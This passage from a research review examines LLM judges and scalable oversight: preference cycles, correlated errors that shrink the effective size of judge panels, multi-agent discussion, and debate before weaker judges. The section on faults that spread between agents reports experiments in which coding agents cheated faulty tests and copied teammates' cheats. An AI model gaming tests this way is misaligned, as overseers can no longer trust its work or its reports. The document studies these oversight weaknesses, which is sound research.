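| Wang and colleagues, September 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o | Any cycle or contradictory tie in a group of five answers | 15% and 24% of groups |
| Gupta and Kumar, April 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 | A cycle | 0.8% to 4.1% of triples |
| Brocai and Becker, September 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini and nano, two Ministral 3 and two Gemma 3 models | A cycle without ties | None |
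| Zarei and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 | A cycle among triples with a consistent winner for every pair | 0% to 1.7% of those triples |

A group of five answers contains ten triples, so if 15% of groups contain a violation, as few as 1.5% of triples may contain one. Gupta and Kumar's data show the same effect for 30 articles with eight summaries each, which form 56 triples per article. When the judges assessed how well the summaries were organised, only a few per cent of triples formed cycles, but between a third and half of the articles had at least one cycle. The rate per article matters more to someone who needs a ranking of all eight summaries.

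Ties explain much of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, and counted a violation if a judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. Most of the violations they counted were of this kind. Brocai and Becker found the same pattern in 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts. They argue that it can be reasonable, since a judge may be able to tell A from C but not B from either. A money pump works against such a judge only if the judge accepts swaps between answers it cannot tell apart.

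The low rate that Zarei and colleagues report covers only triples in which the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples met this condition, and the excluded ones probably included many close comparisons, where cycles are most likely. Even so, the rate is low compared with the 25% that a judge choosing at random would produce in the remaining triples. Judges' preferences therefore seem nearly free of cycles once order effects are removed.

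Data from Feng and colleagues support the same conclusion. Turning Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts on a difficult question into a consistent ranking would require changing at least 4.08 of them on average. Pairs with contradictory verdicts in the two presentation orders account for 3.75 of these changes, so cycles add very little.

Using more of the judge's information also reduces violations. Wang and colleagues added up the probabilities a judge assigned to each outcome (win, loss or tie) across both orders, then chose the outcome with the highest total. The share of groups with a violation fell from 15% to 4% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 24% to 6% for GPT-4o.

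A judge can also give stable rankings that rest on contradictory verdicts. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, June 2026) tested three small open models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Qwen2.5 7B's rankings varied least from run to run in all four datasets, but it produced the most cycles in three of them. Llama 3 8B produced the fewest cycles in all four.

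Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of triples with cycles stayed about the same as they added people to the ranking. This does not rule out near-ties as the cause of the cycles. In a standard model where judges confuse mainly close neighbours and the people are evenly spaced, the share should fall quickly as people are added. But the researchers varied the number of people by drawing random subsets, which have on average the same share of cycles as the full set, whatever causes them.

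### Several consistent orderings in one model

Cycles can also arise when each of a model's answers follows a consistent ordering. In September 2026, Chawla, Thompson and Young proposed in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models behave as if they drew one of several orderings at random for each answer. A model that used the orderings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y equally often would show the same cycle as a majority vote among three judges with those orderings. Asking such a model each question more times and taking the majority answer makes the cycle more likely to appear.

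Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. Depending on the task, the models chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings.

If a model had a single ranking and made random errors, then when it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Chawla and colleagues rejected this pattern for nearly every model and task, and for all of them when they held the wording and order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

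In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted comparisons not used in fitting at least as well as a single ordering did. The orderings do not have to reflect different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations fit a mixture in which two orderings place Denver third among the 50 cities and the most common one places it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States.

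The proposal does not explain the results for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, where the fitted mixture had only one ordering even though the earlier test had rejected a single ordering with random errors. Chawla and colleagues also accept that errors shared across comparisons could produce similar patterns. If the proposal is right for a given model, asking it for a complete ranking in one session should avoid cycles, as long as it uses the same ordering throughout.

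### Coherence as a guide to accuracy

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, although some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training. Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between judges' rates of inconsistent verdicts and their error rates. Paleka and colleagues found weaker correlations overall, of 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for those from news articles. Coherence on the rule about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and -0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the relationship to better models being both more coherent and more accurate.

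Brocai and Becker found that a judge's overall consistency was a poor predictor of how well its ranking matched human ratings. Consistency on pairs that humans rated far apart was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90. Inconsistency on pairs of almost equal texts has little effect on the ranking. For example, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their final rankings matched the teachers' ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

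Reducing incoherence directly does not reliably make judges more accurate or more useful. Gupta and Kumar removed cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the resulting rankings agreed no better with human rankings overall. Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal and had them analyse each summary before comparing, which reduced disagreement between the two orders of presentation by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders on more than half of the pairs, and chose the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass some checks, including the one for negation, by answering 50% to every question. Under their definitions, this strategy passes seven of the ten checks.

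## Tests of panels of AI evaluators

A model that has given the same wrong figure five times will probably give it again. A panel combines answers from several different models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. But studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the models often make the same mistakes, which don't cancel.

### How averaging and voting treat contradictions

Suppose one evaluator gives a claim 60% and its negation 50%, while another gives 55% and 35%. The first pair adds up to 110% and the second to 90%, but the averages, 57.5% and 42.5%, add up to 100%. If both evaluators had answered 60% and 50%, averaging would not have reduced the contradiction.

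A panel that averages its members' estimates is never more incoherent than its members are on average, if incoherence is measured by arbitrage profit, the distance from a set of estimates to the nearest coherent set. This is because the average of the members' nearest coherent sets is also coherent, and the panel's estimates are no further from it than the members' estimates are, on average, from their own nearest coherent sets. The panel can still be more incoherent than its most coherent member.

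Majority voting has no such guarantee. It can turn consistent yes-or-no answers into contradictions, just as it can turn consistent rankings into cycles. In this example, three evaluators decide whether a program works ($p$), whether it is secure ($q$), and whether it both works and is secure.

| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator B | Yes | No | No |
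| Evaluator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most judges say the program works and most say it is secure, but most also deny that it is both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all judges alike and all claims alike can avoid such inconsistencies for every combination of individually consistent judges. An overseer could hold votes only on whether the program works and whether it is secure, then derive the third answer, which would approve the program. The overseer could also hold a single vote on whether it is both, which would reject it.

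Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction as long as the averages aren't rounded to yes or no. If "yes" means 90%, "no" means 10%, and each evaluator treats the two properties as independent, the averages are 63% for $p$, 63% for $q$ and 33% for both. These averages are coherent, but they round to yes for $p$, yes for $q$ and no for both.

### The effective number of judges

The same reasoning applies to errors in general. Suppose that each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of $r$. Each error then has a shared part with variance $r\sigma^2$ and an individual part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by $n$, so the variance of the panel's error is

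$$r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

A panel of $m$ independent judges would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The effective number of judges is the value of $m$ that makes the two equal:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Average correlation, $r$ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
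| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

When the correlation is about 0.44, nine judges are therefore equivalent to two independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the equivalent above 2.3. The formula is exact for average scores but only a guide for majority votes, which also depend on how often many judges are wrong at once.

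### Nine judges worth about two

In May 2026, Kohli published a test of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models acted as judges in four tasks of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. In these three tasks, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. In RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two AI responses, and the benchmark supplied the correct answer.

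| Task | Average error correlation | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions in the last column come from simulated judges that make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, but independently. In MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

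Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number in MNLI at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Choosing judges from different developers would not have helped much either. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60.

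The comparison with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because an overseer needs an answer key to know which judge is best. An overseer who picked one of the nine at random would expect 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel's.

The effective numbers may also exaggerate how much the judges think alike. When people disagree about an item, the majority's answer is a noisy reference for the truth. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Items also differ in difficulty, which makes errors correlated even among judges who work independently. In Kohli's human comparison, ten human labels drawn at random for each item were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, although the labels had only the item in common.

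Still, these effects seem too small to explain the result. The correlation was highest on RewardBench, whose answers don't come from a vote among annotators. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

### Thirty-two judges

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026), Li, Yu and Li repeated Kohli's three sentence tasks with 32 models. By the same formula, the panel was worth 1.97 independent votes in MNLI, 2.23 in SNLI and 2.00 in AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges were. These figures imply an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49 among the 32 models, higher than among Kohli's nine.

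Li, Yu and Li argue that the count depends on what an overseer wants from the panel. Scoring each answer as right or wrong discards which wrong answer a judge gave and counts human disagreement as error. If people split 60/30/10 among three labels, an overseer might want the panel to reproduce that split. Between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task, would match the full human split about as closely as the 32 models did. By extrapolation, adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

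Another measure, based on how varied the judges' deviations from the human split are, gives 4.2 to 6.5. But variety alone does not improve an average, since a judge may differ from the others only because it is less accurate. In a separate test on whether online comments were toxic, 32 judges were equivalent to 2.8 people in variety but only 1.5 in how closely they matched the human split.

Li, Yu and Li also checked all 201,376 possible panels of five, and all 3.4 million panels of seven, on four datasets. In every case, some panel was more accurate than the panel of the most accurate individual models, because those models tended to duplicate each other. Replacing one or two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose each panel from thousands of candidates using the same items on which they measured the gain, so some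 of the gain may be luck.

### Shared mistakes across developers

Larger surveys of models also find shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, pairs agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would agree more often than these random rates even if they erred independently.

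More worryingly, accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and, where they had the data, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Better models may only seem more alike because they have stopped making easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on trick questions and questions with a faulty answer key. But faulty keys don't fully explain the shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.28 between models on simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

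Shared mistakes also bias judges' scores. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even among models of equal accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A panel of similar judges would share this bias, so combining their scores would not cancel it.

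The highest correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

This figure is hard to interpret because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. If two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which are comparable only if those errors were also calculated as forecast minus outcome.

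All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points.

### Shared errors that leave no contradiction

An overseer without an answer key can look for contradictions, but not every shared error produces one. Gorbett and colleagues (November 2026) give the example of two claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so if two models each accept both claims, each has contradicted itself and they certainly share an error. An overseer can establish this without knowing any arithmetic. But if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are wrong but coherent. An overseer who does not know which number is larger cannot distinguish this from two models agreeing on the truth.

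The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, four of which allowed such pairs. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. They also read verdicts from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Training on both claims in each pair taught these probes to answer consistently. On three of the datasets, contradictions then revealed only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors. Removing contradictions from evaluators can therefore also remove evidence of their errors.

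Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. If two judges accept false claims with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both accept a false claim is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both accept the same false claim from about 10% to 8%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4%. Gorbett and colleagues measured the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. The rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another, although the rise could be chance.

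They also trained a classifier to detect shared errors from the models' internal activity. It worked fairly well on familiar datasets but much worse on new ones, and a classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better. Finding a shared error seems to require a more accurate judge rather than a closer comparison of the judges that made it.

### Picking the answer that a panel likes best

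Developers often use evaluators to choose between answers or to train a model to produce answers that score well. Both uses give the evaluators' shared errors more influence, because a high-scoring answer may be good or may be one that the evaluators overrate. Afrin and Shihab analysed this problem in August 2026.

The first result is a proof that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the error they share. If an answer is worse than assumed and every judge overrates it by exactly that difference, the scores do not change. Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their error that averaging already reduces. A panel's average can therefore be accurate when its judges disagree a lot and wrong when they agree closely.

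Their formulas show how selection magnifies the remaining error. In the following example, the true quality of answers and each judge's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The table shows how much the panel overrates the chosen answer on average.

| Panel | Best of 2 | Best of 32 | Best of 1,000 |
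|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.40 | 1.46 | 2.29 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The chosen answer still improves as the developer searches longer, but its score rises faster than its quality. Training could do more harm than searching, since a model can learn to produce answers with the features that the judges overrate. The guarantees that Afrin and Shihab prove may not hold during training.

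Averaging helped somewhat in their experiment with real models. For each of 120 school mathematics problems, five judges scored 32 answers written by a small model that was right 3% of the time. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Panels of five chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and they overrated their choices less. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores did measurably better than the plain average.

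### Faults that spread between agents

The judges in Kohli's study never saw each other's verdicts, so their shared mistakes cannot have come from contact with each other. Contact between agents can also create shared mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, run in November, with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They were told not to write code just to pass the test.

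Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when the cheats were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The reviewer was right to reject the cheats, but other agents could still see in the record a method that passed the test.

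Models differed greatly in how they responded to the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In networks of 256 agents that saw their neighbours' code, 30% cheated after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Separate sessions therefore seem to prevent most of this spread of cheating, though they don't prevent mistakes that the models learned in training.

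These agents were writing code, and copying the cheat let them pass a test they could not pass honestly. An evaluator usually has less to gain from copying a verdict. But when Carro and colleagues had copies of a single model deliberate as judges, correct minorities often gave way to the majority. It seems sensible to have each evaluator record a verdict before it sees any others.

Outside experiments, it is harder to tell whether a fault has spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged the cheating without starting it. Vaid avoids this problem by controlling what each agent sees, although in most of the experiments this involved planting the first cheat.

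### Where panels do help

Panels can smooth out contradictions that differ between members. In *Who can we trust?* (February 2026), Qian, Sun and colleagues had eight small open models compare summaries of news articles in pairs. They turned these comparisons into rankings in two ways, one using each judge's stated probability that a summary was better and the other using only which summary the judge preferred. If a judge's probabilities are fully consistent with a ranking, both methods produce that ranking.

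For six of the eight judges, the ranking agreed better with human ratings when Qian and colleagues discarded the probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities contradicted each other. For the whole panel, the correlation with human ratings was higher with the probabilities (0.49) than without them (0.47). Qian and colleagues conclude that individual inconsistencies tend to average out. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the quality of the rankings rather than a count of the panel's own contradictions.

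As in Kohli's study, the best member did at least as well as the simple panel. Gemma 2 9B alone reached a correlation of 0.504, compared with 0.494 for the panel. Giving more weight to the more consistent judges, which requires no answer key, raised the panel's correlation to 0.505. This weighting cannot correct a bias that most of the judges share and apply consistently, such as a preference for long answers.

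Teams of AI forecasters now do about as well as human experts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but 20 points a year before that.

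This is compatible with heavily correlated errors. The effective number of judges measures how much combining the judges adds, not how accurate the panel is. On RewardBench, for example, Kohli's nine judges had an effective number of only two but were right 93% of the time. The models Spiro tested were also much weaker than current ones. Their Brier scores were 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the Metaculus community.

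The team's success may therefore come more from the skill of its individual bots than from averaging. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on the institute's own benchmark. Comparing the team with a single bot, chosen in advance for its past results, would show how much the other nine contribute.

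## Tests of debate between AI systems

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures. In "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and usually vote at the end. Nobody wins or loses, so "discussion" is a better name. In the procedure Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by showing the judge an opponent's mistake.

### Discussion and the expected belief in the right answer

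In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit of discussion comes from the vote at the end. They tested five copies of a small model on questions from seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. The table shows average accuracy when each copy could read all the others' answers.

| Model | One agent | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
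|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Earlier studies had reported that discussion beat voting. Choi and colleagues think part of this advantage came from software that misread the models' final answers. On school mathematics problems, discussion scored 75% and voting 67% with the older software. When every agent had to write its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and discussion 89%.

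They also offer a theory of why discussion adds so little. In their model, an agent treats each answer it reads as one more vote. Let $p$ be the agent's belief in the right answer before a round, and $S$ the weight of that belief, measured in votes. The agent reads $n$ answers, including its own, of which $c$ are right. Its new belief is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}.$$

If all the agents hold the same belief $p$, then on average $np$ of the answers are right, so the average new belief is $(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p$. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. For example, if five agents each have a belief of 0.6 with a weight of five votes, four right answers raise every agent's belief to 0.7, and two right answers lower it to 0.5. On average, three answers are right, which leaves the belief at 0.6.

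Discussion can make the final vote less accurate. In this example, a vote on the initial answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round of discussion is right only 66.7%, because an unlucky first round misleads all five agents together.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read each other, but can fail when they are arranged in a line or ring and read only their neighbours. Then an uneven first round can make an agent's next change of belief predictable. But if all the agents start with the same belief, the formula still gives no improvement on average across all possible discussions.

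The assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them is more questionable. An agent that reads a proof and notices a mistake in its own work has learned something it could not learn from counting answers. The small models in these experiments seem to have noticed such mistakes too rarely to raise their accuracy. From the first round of discussion to the fifth, the Qwen agents' average accuracy stayed level on most benchmarks, though it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. These averages appear to start after the first exchange, which may itself have lowered accuracy. A single Qwen agent answered 81% of the arithmetic questions correctly, while the five agents averaged 54% after one round.

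Voting also did about as well as discussion when the agents used a 32-billion-parameter model or GPT-4. Discussion did slightly better on medical questions when the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, but the difference after two rounds was only five questions out of 272.

### Ways to make discussion more useful

Discussion should help if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. To find out how much it could help, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, but the method requires an answer key. They also had agents adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time, and accuracy reached about 76%, slightly below that of a simple vote.

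In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten answers to each question and keeping the five that differed most. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. They also trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. If confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the example with five agents, if three right answers count as 1.2 votes each and two wrong ones as 0.9, the belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.63.

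With both changes, Qwen and Llama models beat a simple vote on all eight test sets, by 0.2 to 7 percentage points. But these agents had extra training that the agents in the simple vote lacked. Agents trained to choose the best answer without stating their confidence came within about two points of the full method on average. Variety alone lowered accuracy by about two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, possibly because selecting for variety favours rare answers, which are often wrong.

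Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extend the theory to agents that evaluate the arguments they read, which they call "private critique". Let $\delta$ be the extra weight that this critique gives to the right answer, compared with the agent's existing belief. If each round adds a total weight of $C$, the expected belief rises by

$$\frac{\delta}{S + C}.$$

The weight $S$ grows with every round, so later critiques change the belief less. If $S$ starts at 5, $C$ is 6 and $\delta$ stays at 0.3, the first three rounds add 2.7, 1.8 and 1.3 percentage points. The agents' answers also become more alike, which reduces the effective number of voters. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why discussion often helps in early rounds and does harm later.

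In one study, models were trained to choose between their own conflicting solutions to mathematics problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. Five copies of the trained Qwen3 8B gained 4.9 points from one round of discussion, while copies trained only to solve problems alone lost 0.6 points. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, gained 1.7 points, compared with 0.8 without the discussion training. This method needs questions with known answers, at least during training.

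*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat voting. Hu's proof assumes that at least one agent starts with an answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. Yoa and colleagues therefore let a lead agent answer alone and consult a peer only when the probabilities it assigns to its own words suggest that it is unsure. This uses about 1.3 times the resources of a single agent, but a lead agent that is confident in a wrong answer never consults a peer.

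*When Debate Helps* (2026) also found that discussion helped more when the initial answers left more room for improvement because the right answer was already among them. Discussion is therefore unlikely to help much when every agent starts with a wrong answer, as happened on some items in Kohli's study.

### Opponents before a weaker judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a large early test of debate before AI judges, using nine tasks. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser must argue for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. It also led to more accurate verdicts than a judge answering alone when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, but on other tasks it helped little or not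 at all.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges believed the adviser about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. After a debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) discusses the experiments behind *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The judge could see the whole problem and had to decide whether a stronger model's answer was correct. With one-sided advice, the stronger model defended its answer. In a debate, a second copy of that model decided for itself whether the answer was right and argued for its view. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

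The table shows the gain in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last three columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checking with one-sided advice | Checking with full debate | Checking with the critic's first message only |
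|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | -0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In every pairing, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not predict success. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges often stopped checking for themselves once there was a critic, so the debate partly replaced their own work.

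In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to $s$. The program rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$. With one-sided advice, the judge repeated the sample tests and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. For three nodes, the subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, so a sum of 3 is impossible, but the program accepts it. The judge checked this case and rejected the program.

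In an unsuccessful case, a program used a formula that was correct for every input except $n = 0$, and the critic explained the error before the judge ruled. The judge, GPT-OSS 20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for $n = 0$. The program had no such rule and printed the wrong number, 4, but the judge confidently rejected the objection.

The relative importance of the two conditions is uncertain, because there were only five pairings, and both conditions held in the three successful ones and neither held in the other two. The case of $n = 0$ suggests that the judge's behaviour matters separately, because the critic was right. The size of the gain also depended on the instructions given to the judge. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain shrank under a simpler prompt, because the original prompt had made the judge reject many correct answers when it heard only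 one side.

In the successful pairings, removing everything after the critic's first message left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Asking an independent critic for one objection may therefore work as well as a full debate while using less computation.

Objections are also less useful when a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct result through nonsensical steps, even on recent olympiad problems. If a critic correctly points out such a step, the judge may reject a correct answer.

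*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a less adversarial scheme, in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the scheme beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow than an argument, but advisers who share a mistake can agree on a wrong answer.

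### How a few fact-checks can mislead a judge

In an experiment from April 2026, letting judges check a few facts made their verdicts worse. The questions concerned the politics and history of three fictional continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B could read a description of the continent, and one argued for a correct answer while the other argued for an incorrect one. The judge could not read the description, but could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

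| Fact-checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
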